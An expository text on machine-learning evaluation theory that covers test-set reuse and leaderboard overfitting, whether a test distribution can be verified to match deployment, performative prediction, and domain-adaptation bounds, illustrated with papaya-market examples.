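Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together are sufficient for inferring expected error from a test score: the test data are independent of the model, they are i.i.d., and there are enough of them. The third condition is easy to misjudge when cases depend on one another. For a test set of 100 videos with 1,000 frames each, the margin of error can be 13.6 percentage points, but someone who counted every frame as an independent case would calculate 0.4.

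### Testing many models at once

A developer who tests many models and reports the best one is more likely to be misled by luck. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates this with a cartoon in which scientists test one colour of jelly bean after another for a link with acne, until one passes by chance.

If the developer fixes all k models before seeing any test results, the probability that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most the sum of the bounds for each model, which is 2ke^(−2ε²n) (Blum and Hardt, 2015, *The Ladder*). The margin becomes √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n)). At 95% confidence, this gives the following margins in percentage points.

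| Models fixed in advance | 1,000 test cases | 10,000 test cases | 100,000 test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 7.3 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.4 | 3.0 | 0.9 |

With 10,000 test cases, going from one model to a thousand widens the margin of error by less than one percentage point, because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of models. Researchers can therefore evaluate a very large number of models on a single test set, as long as nobody uses the test results to design the models.

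### Which equality each guarantee needs

The PAC guarantee is that a learning algorithm will probably return a good rule. It holds before anyone tests the rule, but it extends to actual use only if P_train = P_deploy. A test score measures how well one finished model performs, and it extends to actual use only if P_test = P_deploy.

The newcomer could have either guarantee without the other. If the market sells the same mix of papayas all year and some rule about the 20 kinds is perfect, tasting 370 papayas is enough for the PAC guarantee, without a test. If the newcomer learns only from orange papayas and then tests the rule on 200 papayas picked at random in the rainy season, the PAC guarantee doesn't apply to that season. The test score still estimates the rule's accuracy for that season to within 9.6 points, though that accuracy may well be low.

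When P_test and P_deploy differ, their total variation distance adds to the margin of error. With 10,000 test cases and a distance of 0.10, the error in deployment could differ from the test error by up to 11.4 percentage points. Collecting a million more test cases from P_test would nearly eliminate the 1.4 points due to chance but would not reduce the 10 points due to the difference between the distributions.

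People often conflate the two guarantees because a random split makes P_train = P_test, which means that either both distributions match P_deploy or neither does. One can match P_deploy without the other only when the test cases come from a different source than the training examples.

The formula for many models also applies to PAC learning. If k is the number of rules in H, the formula covers every rule the learner could choose. For the million or so rules about 20 kinds of papaya, 10,000 tasted papayas give a margin of 3.0 points for all of them at once. The learner can then pick the rule with the fewest mistakes on those same papayas and still trust its score to within 3.0 points. Textbooks prove the agnostic PAC guarantee for finite sets of rules this way. A held-out test doesn't need a margin wide enough for all of H, since it only has to cover the models that someone actually tests.

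### How reuse breaks independence

Developers rarely fix their models in advance. They test one, look at the score, change something and test again. The later models then depend on the test cases through the earlier scores, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to them.

Blum and Hardt show how badly this can go wrong by describing an attack on a competition leaderboard. Suppose there are 10,000 hidden test labels, each "yes" or "no" with equal probability. A contestant submits 1,000 lists of random guesses. By luck, about half of the lists are right on more than half of the labels, and those lists average about 50.4% correct. The contestant keeps those lists and submits a final list that gives each case their majority answer.

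Each list that the contestant keeps matches slightly more than half of the hidden labels, and a vote among 500 of them combines these small advantages. The final list will be right on about 57% of the test labels. On fresh cases the same procedure would be right half the time, because the contestant has learned nothing except a little about these particular labels. In Blum and Hardt's own simulation, with 4,000 labels used for the leaderboard and 8,000 others, the final list scored well on the leaderboard and no better than chance on the rest.

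The 7-point error is three times the 2.3-point margin for 1,000 models. That margin holds for the 1,000 random lists, which the contestant wrote without any feedback, but not for the vote, because the scores determined which lists went into it. A valid margin for the vote must cover every vote that could have resulted. Each list is either kept or discarded, so there are up to 2^1,000 possible votes, and the formula gives a margin of 18.7 points.

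When k models are scored on the same n test examples, the margin of error grows like √(ln k/n) if all the models were fixed in advance. If the developer instead uses earlier scores to choose later models, the number of models they might end up with can double with every score, so the possible error grows like √(k/n).

A held-out score can be too high even if nobody cheats. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 held-out cases and 10,000 attributes. The attributes were random noise and the labels were coin tosses, so no model could have a true accuracy above 50%. As a seemingly sensible precaution, the analyst kept an attribute only if its correlation with the label was large enough in both sets and had the same sign in both. The analyst then let the 500 attributes with the strongest training correlations vote on the label. The model's accuracy was above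 63% on the held-out set because the analyst had used the held-out labels to choose the attributes.

A whole field can overfit in the same way. *Clever Methods of Overfitting* describes "overfitting by review", in which ten people submit papers to a conference and the conference accepts the one with the best result. It also warns about datasets that researchers have used for a decade, because each new method builds on earlier methods that did well on the same data.

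### Two remedies from 2015

The methods in both 2015 papers limit how much information each test reveals. Dwork and colleagues proposed a procedure called Thresholdout, which gives the analyst only indirect access to the held-out set. When the analyst submits a model, the procedure compares the model's training and held-out scores. If they are close, the analyst gets back only the training score and learns little about the held-out cases. If they are far apart, the analyst gets the held-out score with random noise added.

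Thresholdout can answer a number of queries exponential in n, as long as the analyst overfits fewer than roughly n² times. In the noise experiment, it reported accuracy close to 50%. In a second experiment, where 20 of the attributes carried real information, the analyst could still use it to find a good model.

Under Blum and Hardt's Ladder, a leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The random lists in the attack then reveal almost nothing, because few of them beat the best so far. The Ladder's error is at most of the order of (log k/n)^(1/3). Quadrupling the number of submissions can double the error of an ordinary leaderboard, but it raises the Ladder's bound by only a few per cent.

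The Ladder achieves this by accurately tracking only the best score instead of scoring every submission accurately. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) explains why a concession like this is necessary. Under standard assumptions about which computations are hard, no efficient method can keep even mild statistical validity for more than about n² queries if each query can depend on earlier answers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a textbook chapter on evaluation, still teaches both reusable held-out sets and the Ladder.

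### Why popular test sets lasted

Blum and Hardt also tried the Ladder on real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Kaggle splits its test data into a public part, which contestants can score against repeatedly, and a private part that decides the final ranking. After 1,785 submissions, the scores of the top 50 on the two parts differed by no more than chance would explain. These submissions did slightly worse on the public part, whereas overfitting would have made them do better there.

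*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) later compared scores on the public and private parts of the test data in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, and also found "little evidence of substantial overfitting". The comparison is clean because contestants got no feedback from the private part during the contest. But Kaggle limits how often contestants can submit, and contestants know that the private part decides who wins, so they have less opportunity and less reason to overfit than researchers with unlimited access to a public test set.

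Public benchmarks have no private half, so researchers built new test sets by repeating the procedure that produced the original ones. Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, did this for SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia articles, and found no evidence of overfitting from reuse after more than five years. Similar work on handwritten digits and the ImageNet photographs also found little or none, although accuracy on the new ImageNet photographs fell for other reasons. Newer models kept their lead on the rebuilt ImageNet test set. If reuse had caused the drop, they should have lost that lead, because their designers had more feedback from the old test set.

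This was a surprise because a standard textbook, which Miller quotes, warns that a reused test set will understate the true error of the chosen model, "sometimes substantially". In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) proposed that the models people test are too alike for the worst case to occur. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that, on average, both models were right or both were wrong on 85% of the photographs, compared with the 62% expected if the models had made their mistakes independently.

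Similarity helps because a test set that happens to be unusually easy or hard for one model is also easy or hard for others that make the same mistakes. A thousand identical models, for example, have only one chance of a misleading score between them, but the usual formula counts a thousand. Mania and colleagues measured a modest benefit on ImageNet. They first calculated the standard bound exactly, instead of using Hoeffding's approximation, and found that the 50,000 validation images could serve 257,397 models fixed in advance, with every score within one percentage point of the truth at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's formula allows only 550. Taking similarity into account raised the exact figure about fourfold, and by much more under an extra assumption about the models' predictions.

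These figures are for models fixed in advance, but the puzzle is about models that depend on earlier scores. Mania and colleagues prove a better bound for that case, but it holds only if some small collection of models resembles everything the developer might have tried. Agreement among 66 published models is only suggestive evidence that such a collection exists.

Blum and Hardt suggested another explanation, which is that researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats the old best are in effect running the Ladder by hand. Others have pointed to the large number of possible labels in some benchmarks, or to analysts making little use of old results. Mania and colleagues expect the full explanation to combine several of these.

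*train test split* (2025) argues that real overestimates are probably worse than simulations suggest, because researchers explore models unsystematically and don't publish negative results. The findings about reuse also don't cover models trained on the test questions themselves. Such a model is not independent of the test data, even if nobody used test scores to adjust it.

Moritz Hardt co-wrote both 2015 papers, as well as the study of Kaggle competitions and the paper on similarity, and he published a book on benchmarks in 2026. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, its chapter on test-set reuse concludes that reuse doesn't always invalidate the inference from test error to expected error. They add that the error margins may become much wider, so a reliable inference needs more test cases.

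Hardt previewed the book in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He writes that machine-learning researchers put test sets on the internet, although statisticians recommended locking them in a vault, and that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". On this view, the 2015 papers were right about the harm that reusing a test set can do, but their worst case poorly predicted what researchers would do.

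Hardt also argues that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models, because accuracy figures change from one dataset to the next while rankings often don't. Rankings on a single test set are also more precise when the models make similar errors, because the difference between two models' scores depends only on the cases that exactly one of them gets wrong. If those are 15% of 10,000 test cases, the standard error of the difference is at most 0.39 percentage points, compared with up to 0.62 if they are 38%. That precision helps a developer choose between two models, but the developer still needs the chosen model's error rate, measured on cases from P_deploy, to know how often it will fail in use.

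## Can a match with deployment be verified?

A developer whose labelled cases all come from P_test would like to check that it matches P_deploy. There is a strong case that nobody can do this before release. It has four premises:

1. Deployment cases usually arrive without labels, and unlabelled cases do not determine a model's error.
2. No test on a limited sample can separate certain pairs of distributions, even some that have no cases in common.
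3. Deployment lies in the future, and past stability is evidence of future stability only if the future resembles the past.
4. Releasing a model can change the cases it meets.

All four are true, but each leaves some ways of checking open, so it isn't obvious how much follows from them.

### What unlabelled cases leave open

The newcomer to the island can count this season's colours by walking past the stalls, but has to taste a papaya to learn its label. Last season, 80% of the papayas were orange, and 90% of the orange ones and 40% of the green ones were tasty. The rule "buy orange, refuse green" had an error of 16%. This season the stalls are again 80% orange. That count is consistent with nothing having changed, but also with the labels having reversed, so that only 10% of the orange papayas and 60% of the green ones are tasty. If they have reversed, the same rule has an error of 0.8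 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%.

The stalls look the same in both worlds, so any method that uses only their appearance must give the same estimate in both. An estimate of 50% is wrong by 34 points in each world, and any other estimate is wrong by more than that in one of them.

Suppose a developer knows the full training distribution and the exact probability of every input in deployment. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that these facts, together with any assumptions about the shift, determine an arbitrary classifier's deployment accuracy if and only if they determine P_deploy(y|x), the probability of each label given the input.

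Suppose two versions of P_deploy(y|x) both fit everything the developer knows. A classifier that predicts "tasty" exactly where that label is more probable under the first version than under the second is more accurate under the first. The developer cannot tell which version is true, and so cannot tell which accuracy the classifier will have in deployment.

Ruling out wholesale reversals does not solve the problem. Suppose the newcomer finds that only 50% of this season's papayas are orange, and knows that the cause is either covariate shift or label shift. Under covariate shift, the same share of each colour is tasty as before, and the rule's error is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%. Under label shift, tasty papayas are still orange 90% of the time and bad ones 40% of the time, so the share of tasty papayas must have fallen from 80% to 20%, and the rule's error is 34%. Garg and colleagues give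 a similar example and conclude that no single method of estimating accuracy can work for every kind of shift.

Real shifts may seldom be so contrived, and a method could still work well on the ones that occur. Garg and colleagues themselves propose such a method, Average Thresholded Confidence. If a model is right on 90% of held-out cases, the method finds the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed. It then estimates the model's accuracy in deployment as the share of unlabelled deployment cases above that level. On natural shifts from the ImageNet photographs, such as a newly collected set, one version was off by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

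The same version did much worse when deployment included subgroups missing from training, as if a model had learned "dog" from some breeds and was then tested on others. Its average error on four such datasets ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points. It would also give the same answer in both papaya worlds, because a model's confidence depends only on the inputs. The objection is right about many shifts, but a developer who relies on it assumes that the next shift will be like those on which the method worked.

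### Samples that cannot tell two sources apart

Suppose an analyst sees n independent cases and has to decide whether they come from P or from Q. The test's false-alarm rate, α, is the probability that it reports Q when the source is P, and its power is the probability that it reports Q when the source is Q. Wasserman (2015), in *The Role of Assumptions in Machine Learning and Statistics*, gives a bound due to the statistician Lucien Le Cam. For any small ε, if the total variation distance between P and Q is at most about

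ε²/(4n),

then no test with false-alarm rate α has power above α + ε/2.

With 1,000 cases and ε = 0.1, this distance is 0.0000025. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will detect a real difference of that size at most 10% of the time. More data would make this particular Q detectable, but for every sample size there are other distributions too close to detect reliably.

This is a weak argument against trusting a test score. Moving from P to Q can't change a model's error rate by more than the total variation distance between them, so it adds at most one mistake in 400,000 cases. Wasserman instead uses the bound to criticize the assumptions behind many theorems of high-dimensional statistics, such as exact linearity. He calls an assumption fragile if it holds for P but fails for some Q that no test can reliably distinguish from P. Average error is not fragile in this way, though the average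 of an unbounded score such as log-loss can be.

Two distributions can be far apart and still be hard to distinguish from samples. Suppose each input is a list of 40 yes-or-no answers, so there are 2^40 possible inputs, or about 1.1 trillion. Someone splits them at random into two halves of 2^39 and keeps the split secret. The test cases are drawn uniformly at random from one half, and the deployment cases are drawn the same way from either that half or the other. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0 if they use the same half and 1 if they don't. A model could be right about every input in the test half and wrong about every input in the other, so its error in deployment would be either 0% or 100%.

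An analyst now draws 1,000 unlabelled inputs from each source. If the sources use different halves, no input can appear in both samples. If they use the same half, each of the million pairs of one test input and one deployment input matches with probability 1/2^39, so the expected number of matches is about 0.0000018. Because the split is random and secret, only a match could distinguish the two situations. The analyst will almost certainly see no match in either, and no test can improve on the accuracy of a coin toss by more than about one part in a million.

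With about 740,000 draws from each source, we would expect one match. That is feasible for 40 answers, but the number of draws grows very quickly as the number of answers increases. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) cites the standard result that a related task, checking whether a source gives every list of k yes-or-no answers the same probability, takes on the order of 2^(k/2) samples. For a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, that is about 10^118. On continuous inputs, no finite number of samples is enough for the general task.

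Keeping the labels fixed doesn't remove the difficulty for learners either. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) studies covariate shift where one of a small set of rules is perfect on the deployment cases. Even under strong further assumptions about how the two distributions are related, the total number of samples a learner needs grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows.

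A fair objection is that real distributions don't differ by a secret random split of the inputs. If green papayas replace orange ones, the simple rule "is it orange?" detects the change. Bun and colleagues build on this idea by testing only whether some rule in a chosen set picks out noticeably different shares of the two distributions. One of their examples tests whether a small decision tree describes a subgroup that is over-represented among patients with a disease. For a set of rules with VC dimension d, on the order of d/ε² samples are enough to detect any difference larger than ε, however many inputs are possible. Testable learning, a related framework, uses checks of this type to decide when a learner should decline to answer.

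Passing the test rules out the differences that the chosen rules can express. This limits the change in the model's error only if one of those rules picks out the model's mistakes, and unlabelled inputs don't show where the mistakes are. Labels nearly remove this problem. In the example of the two halves, one labelled deployment input would show whether the model is right about all the deployment inputs or wrong about all of them.

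### Hume and the next case

Even a developer who knew today's deployment distribution perfectly could not be certain that it would stay the same tomorrow. David Hume published the classic account of this difficulty in 1739. In *The Problem of Induction*, Henderson reconstructs Hume's account as a dilemma.

Bread has always nourished us, and we expect the next loaf to do so too. According to Hume, the inference relies on the principle that "instances, of which we have had no experience, must resemble those" we have experienced. Henderson calls this the Uniformity Principle. Hume recognised two kinds of argument that might support it:

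- Pure reasoning establishes only what nobody can deny without contradiction, and "it implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change".
- Arguments from experience all presuppose that the future will be like the past, so using one to support the principle would be circular.

Hume concluded that no argument supports the principle that the future will resemble the past, and that habit leads people to expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them. His conclusion also applies to a developer who infers that a distribution will be stable next month because it has been stable for 100 months.

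Laplace's rule of succession gives a probable conclusion instead of a certain one, but it assumes the resemblance between past and future that the developer hoped to derive from it. If an event has happened w times out of N, the rule gives the probability that it will happen next as (w + 1)/(N + 2). For 100 stable months out of 100, that is 101/102, or about 99%. The formula treats the months as independent draws with one fixed, unknown chance of stability, and takes every value of that chance to be equally likely beforehand. The assumption behind such models is exchangeability, which Henderson describes as a natural formal version of Hume's assumption that the past resembles the future.

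According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), the philosopher Gilbert Harman introduced PAC learning to other philosophers in a series of lectures, which he and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni developed into a book, *Reliable Reasoning*. In *Precis of “Reliable Reasoning”*, Harman and Kulkarni (2009) argue that justifying an inductive method requires assessing its reliability, meaning how likely its conclusions are to be correct. For a set of rules with finite VC dimension, the guarantees of learning theory provide this assessment, including how many examples are enough.

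This is an advance on one part of the problem, since Hume gave no account of how much experience is enough, but it doesn't explain why experience should bear on new cases at all. Harman and Kulkarni state that "in the simplest case" the same unknown distribution applies to the data and to the new cases, which is the Uniformity Principle in mathematical form. Strevens (2009), in *Remarks on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"*, observes that anyone who assumes there is a regularity for a method to converge on already assumes a kind of uniformity in nature.

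Strevens also objects that theories of this type justify methods but never the beliefs those methods produce. From such a theory, a traveller boarding a plane could learn only that the method behind aerodynamics will eventually reach the truth. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2008), in *Reliable Reasoning*, a review of the book, had already described a theorem of Vapnik's that partly answers this objection. For a fixed sample size, and with a chosen probability, a rule's expected error is at most its error on the sample plus a calculable margin. The traveller can therefore have an upper bound on the expected error, but only for flights from the same distribution as the past ones.

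One might object that Hume's argument proves too much, since it applies equally to the expectations that bread will nourish us and that bridges will hold, and people still eat bread and cross bridges. If the assumption of a shared distribution were no less secure than these expectations, developers would have no special reason to worry about it.

The assumption that a distribution will stay the same is usually much less secure than the assumption that the laws of nature will. John Foster, whom Henderson quotes, tried to answer Hume by arguing that a law of nature confined to one period would be "more mysterious" than a law that holds at all times. Even if Foster is right about laws, a distribution can change without any mystery. A market may sell orange papayas in the dry season and green ones after the rains, though the laws of botany stay the same. A developer can therefore set Hume's problem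 aside, as everybody does in daily life, and still have good reason to doubt that a particular distribution will last.

### Models that change their own cases

The lender whose applicants all switched to Oxfords caused its own distribution shift. This effect is called performativity, and Perdomo and colleagues introduced a mathematical framework for it, performative prediction, in 2020. Hardt (2026) points out in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that predictions can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. A recommendation can fulfil itself because users click on whatever a model ranks highly, while a traffic forecast can defeat itself when drivers crowd onto the recommended road.

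In their review of *Reliable Reasoning*, Kelly and Mayo-Wilson note that enacting a policy can change the distribution, and that the bound on predictive error applies only to the original distribution. In their example, nicotine stains on clothes are a good predictor of lung cancer, but they would not be after a government laundry campaign.

A developer therefore can't collect data from P_deploy before release, because part of what shapes P_deploy has not happened yet. This is a reasonable default assumption for models that make decisions about people. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes it as happening whenever a prediction concerns people, which seems too broad, since a forecast that nobody sees or acts on has no effect.

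The usual way to cope is to retrain on the new data, release the model again and repeat. Hardt analyses this loop with a simple equation. When a model predicts h(x) for an input x, the average outcome is

αf\*(x) + βh(x),

where f\* is a stable signal that does not depend on the model, α is its strength, and β measures how strongly predictions feed back into outcomes.

Hardt's example is a platform that predicts how long visitors will watch a video and gives more prominence to videos with high predictions. Suppose visitors would watch a video for 10 minutes on its quality alone, and each predicted minute adds half a minute of viewing (β = 0.5). The platform predicts 10 minutes, and visitors watch for 15. It retrains and predicts 15, and they watch for 17.5. With further retraining, the predictions approach 20 minutes, where prediction and outcome agree. At that point the deployment distribution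 matches the one the model was last trained on, but the match is a result of repeatedly deploying and retraining the model.

The predictions settle on their own only if β is between −1 and 1. At β = 1.5, they go from 10 to 25 to 47.5 and keep growing. Hardt proves that with a penalty of size δ on large predictions, they settle whenever |β| is below 1 + δ. With δ = 3, the video's predictions settle at 4 minutes, while visitors watch for 16. The predictions for different videos are in the right proportions, but all of them are much too low. A distribution can therefore stop changing while the model is still inaccurate.

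Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback. In the first version of the example, successive predictions are 10, 15 and 17.5. The second change is half the first, so β is 0.5, and the platform can calculate the final value of 20 without waiting for it. This calculation assumes that the quality signal and the feedback stay constant in the meantime. If they drift, the ratio of the changes may no longer equal β. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, describes convergence results for many other settings, including generative models trained partly on their own output, all of which rely on some assumption about how the data respond to the model. These results show that deploying a model doesn't always make its training data out of date, since retraining can reach a point where the two match, but retraining can't verify a match before the first release.

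### Finding a mismatch

A developer can discover a mismatch even without being able to confirm a match. If every papaya in the test set was orange and half of this week's are green, the developer can tell without labels that the distributions differ. Garg and colleagues cite both theoretical and practical work on detecting shifts in the inputs.

Such a test can miss a change in the labels, and it can detect a difference that leaves the model's error exactly as it was, as in the example of the disease that became rarer. With enough data, it will also detect differences too small to matter. Given a million papayas from each season, a change in the orange share from 50.0% to 50.2% would usually be statistically significant, although it could alter the error of a colour-based rule by at most 0.2 percentage points if papayas of each colour are as likely to be good as before.

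Another argument supports assuming stability until something contradicts it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before time t and blue otherwise. Every green emerald examined before t fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Similarly, all the data from before a release fit both "the distribution never changes" and "the distribution changes on release day".

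The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two policies for predicting the colour of emeralds. The first predicts green until a blue emerald turns up, and eventually settles on the truth whether the emeralds are all green or switch to blue at some time t. The second always expects a switch just ahead, and never reaches the truth if the emeralds stay green. This favours assuming stability while watching for change. But it gives no assurance on any particular day, because, in William James's phrase, "no bell tolls" when the learner has reached the right answer. The first policy also depends on someone looking at the emeralds after t, and in deployment the mistakes made before anyone notices a switch can be serious.

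### A match by design

For some uses, the developer can make P_test and P_deploy equal. Suppose an archive has a million old letters to sort by subject, and the collection is complete. The archivists pick 10,000 at random, label them by hand and test the model on them. Because every letter was equally likely to be picked, the model's error on the sample is within 1.4 points of its error on the whole archive with 95% confidence, by the same formula as for any held-out test. This requires no assumption about how people wrote the letters. The sample comes from the same source as the rest of the archive, and the model's answers don't change the letters.

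This guarantee comes from the random draw, and philosophers have debated whether an ordinary, non-random sample could provide it too. The debate concerns a defence of induction by Donald Williams and David Stove. As Henderson presents it, they argue that most large samples closely match their population, so a given large sample probably does too. Critics replied that this follows only if every possible sample was equally likely to be drawn. Defenders answered that we do not need to know that the samples were equally likely, as long as we have no reason to think the sampling favoured some members of the population over others.

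Developers of machine-learning models usually do have such a reason. They know that their data came from particular hospitals, websites or months, and that the model will also be used on data from others. So even on the defenders' own terms, these developers cannot use the argument.

The result holds only for the letters on the list, so it would not cover emails if the archive started to accept them.

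### Labelling cases from live use

The most direct check is to take a random sample of the cases a released model has recently handled, find the correct labels and count the mistakes. With 1,000 labelled cases from last month, the margin of error is 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. The check works for covariate shift, label shift, concept shift and any mixture of them, because it uses the correct labels rather than inferring them. The result also reflects any effect the model has had on the cases it handles.

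Even a small labeled sample can reveal a large rise in error. Suppose a model had an error of 5% at release, and its owner labels 200 random cases each month and investigates if the model got more than 20 wrong. If the error is still 5%, the chance of a false alarm in a given month is well under 1%. If the error has risen to 15%, the check will detect the rise that month about 97% of the time.

The difficulty is getting labels from the deployment distribution. Garg and colleagues work with unlabelled data because they consider collecting these labels prohibitively expensive and time-consuming, especially if the distribution keeps changing. The time needed varies greatly between tasks. A person can check the subject of a letter in a minute, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and by then the results describe applicants from years ago.

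The sample must also include cases whose outcomes go unobserved because of the model's decisions. A newcomer who buys only orange papayas never learns whether the green ones are tasty. When 90% of orange papayas are tasty, the rule's error is 10% on the newcomer's purchases but 16% over the whole market. If every green papaya became tasty, the error over the whole market would rise to 28%, while the error on purchases would stay at 10%. To estimate the error over the whole market, the newcomer has to buy some green papayas at random, even though the rule predicts that they aren't tasty. Similarly, a lender would have to make some loans that it would refuse if it followed its model.

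Sometimes a prediction is made to prevent what it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* gives the example of a timely warning about a medical condition. If treatment then prevents the condition, the warning is a mistake by a simple count. The model's owner has to decide whether the label means "became ill" or "would have become ill without treatment", and for treated patients, live data show only whether they became ill.

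An unreleased model has no data from deployment. Its developer can give it to a random 1% of users and label a sample of the results, which estimates its error at that scale. The error may be different after a full release, because wider use can change the conditions the model works in. If 1% of drivers follow an app onto a quiet side road, the road stays quiet, but it may become congested if all drivers do.

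### What still has to be assumed

Labelled live samples verify a match with deployment for recent cases, and random sampling ensures one for cases on a finished list. For a model in continuing use, no sample covers the next month, so assuming that the match will continue is always an extrapolation from the last month measured. The first release of a model that affects people requires a larger extrapolation.

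The developer can at least estimate an upper limit on the following month's error. Suppose 1,000 labelled cases from last month show an error of 5%, and the distribution moves by a total variation distance of at most 0.02 a month. Adding 4.3 percentage points for sampling error and 2 for the shift in distribution, the following month's error should be no higher than 11.3%, with 95% confidence. The limit of 0.02 is an assumption that the developer can't verify from last month's data.

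Other kinds of reasons can support the assumption of a match. A newcomer who has counted papaya colours at the stalls for 100 days and seen no change has some evidence about day 101. A newcomer who also knows when the rains come and which papayas ripen after them can say whether day 101 is likely to be different. That knowledge is inductive too, so it would not have satisfied Hume, but it draws on a much longer record than 100 days at the stalls.

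## Guarantees when the distributions differ

A developer who expects deployment data to differ from training data needs some other assumption to connect the two. A bound on the total variation distance between the distributions is sufficient, but often too restrictive to be useful in practice. For example, the distance is 1 if every deployment photograph has a date stamp and no training photograph does. Learning theorists have therefore looked for assumptions that allow harmless differences and still support a proof.

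Below, P is the training distribution and Q is the deployment distribution. The learner has labelled examples from P and, in most of the results, unlabelled inputs from Q. Researchers call this problem domain adaptation.

### A bound with a hidden term

In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David and colleagues replace total variation distance with the HΔH-divergence, which depends on H, the set of rules the learner considers. Any two rules in H disagree with some probability under P and some probability under Q. The HΔH-divergence is twice the largest difference between these two probabilities over all pairs of rules in H. A date stamp adds nothing to the divergence if no rule in H uses the stamp.

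Their bound holds for every rule h in H:

err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + ½d(P, Q) + λ.

Here d(P, Q) is the divergence, and λ is the lowest combined error, err_P(h′) + err_Q(h′), of any single rule h′ in H.

Suppose the newcomer's rule is wrong about 5% of dry-season papayas, and half the divergence between the seasons is 0.10. The best single rule for both seasons, h\*, is wrong about 1% of papayas in each, so λ is 0.02. The newcomer's error after the rains is then at most 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.17. The proof takes three steps:

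1. In the dry season, the newcomer's rule and h\* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which is at most 5% + 1% = 6% of papayas.
2. After the rains, they can disagree on at most 10 points more, or 16%.
3. The newcomer's rule can be wrong only where it disagrees with h\* or where h\* is wrong, which is at most 16% + 1% = 17%.

A held-out test estimates the first term of the bound, and unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the second. The developer trains a classifier to tell which of the two sources each input came from. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the divergence. Finding the best classifier is intractable for most sets of rules, so Ben-David and colleagues use an approximation in their experiments. The theorem's allowance for sampling error is also large. For the rectangle rules about papayas, it is 36 percentage points at 95% confidence with 10,000 unlabelled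 papayas from each season, and 4.4 points with a million from each.

The newcomer can't estimate λ without tasting papayas from the new season. In the market where 80% of the papayas are orange in both seasons, a newcomer who considers only colour and buys orange has an error of 0.16 in the first season. The divergence is zero because the proportions of colours are the same. If 90% of orange papayas and 40% of green ones are still tasty, λ is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, so the bound is 0.48, while the true error is 0.16. If the labels have reversed, every rule's errors in the two seasons add up to 1, so λ is 1 and the bound is 1.16, while the true error is 0.84. The bound is loose even when nothing has changed, because λ includes the unavoidable mistakes from both seasons.

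In practice, developers use their knowledge of the task to argue that λ is small. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter trained on the email of existing users and then given to a new user. People receive different email but mostly agree on what counts as spam, so one filter could probably serve them all. This is a good reason to expect a small λ, but it doesn't provide a numerical estimate.

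With a few labels from the new user, the learner can minimise a weighted average of its error on the new user's messages, with weight α, and its error on the old ones, with weight 1 − α. For any filter in H, this average differs from the error on the new user's email by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). With equal weights and the figures from the first papaya example, the bound is 6 percentage points.

### Why covariate shift is not enough

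Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no learner can do without λ, even under covariate shift, where the correct label for each input stays the same.

One of their examples can be restated with papayas. In the dry season, every papaya weighs an odd number of grams between 500 and 1,500 and tastes bad. After the rains, every papaya weighs an even number of grams and tastes good. H contains the rules that label a papaya tasty if it weighs less than some cutoff. This is covariate shift, because no weight occurs in both seasons, so no weight changes its label. The divergence is tiny, because any range of weights contains almost the same share of the odd weights as of the even ones. Yet a learner that fits the dry-season data will be wrong about nearly every papaya after the rains.

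Neither a small divergence nor a small λ guarantees success under covariate shift. In both cases, for any learner and any number of examples, there is a labelling of the inputs for which the learner's error under Q is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

The proof uses two labellings that agree on every training input and disagree on every deployment input. The learner receives the same data under both, so it returns the same rule, and that rule's deployment errors under the two labellings add up to 1. For any given sample, at least one of these errors is therefore 1/2 or more. So under at least one of the labellings, the learner's deployment error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

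By the earlier bound, a small divergence and a small λ are together enough for a guarantee, and also assuming covariate shift adds nothing. As in the no-free-lunch theorem, the bad labelling depends on the learner, so the result does not show how often real shifts are this bad. But it relies on the training and test data having no inputs in common, which often happens. Ben-David and colleagues point out that a shared input is unlikely when possible inputs far outnumber the samples, and without shared inputs, any labels are consistent with covariate shift.

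### Changing the data to reduce the visible terms

A learner can use unlabelled deployment inputs to make its training data resemble deployment data more closely. The simplest way is to give more weight to training examples whose inputs are more common under Q than in training.

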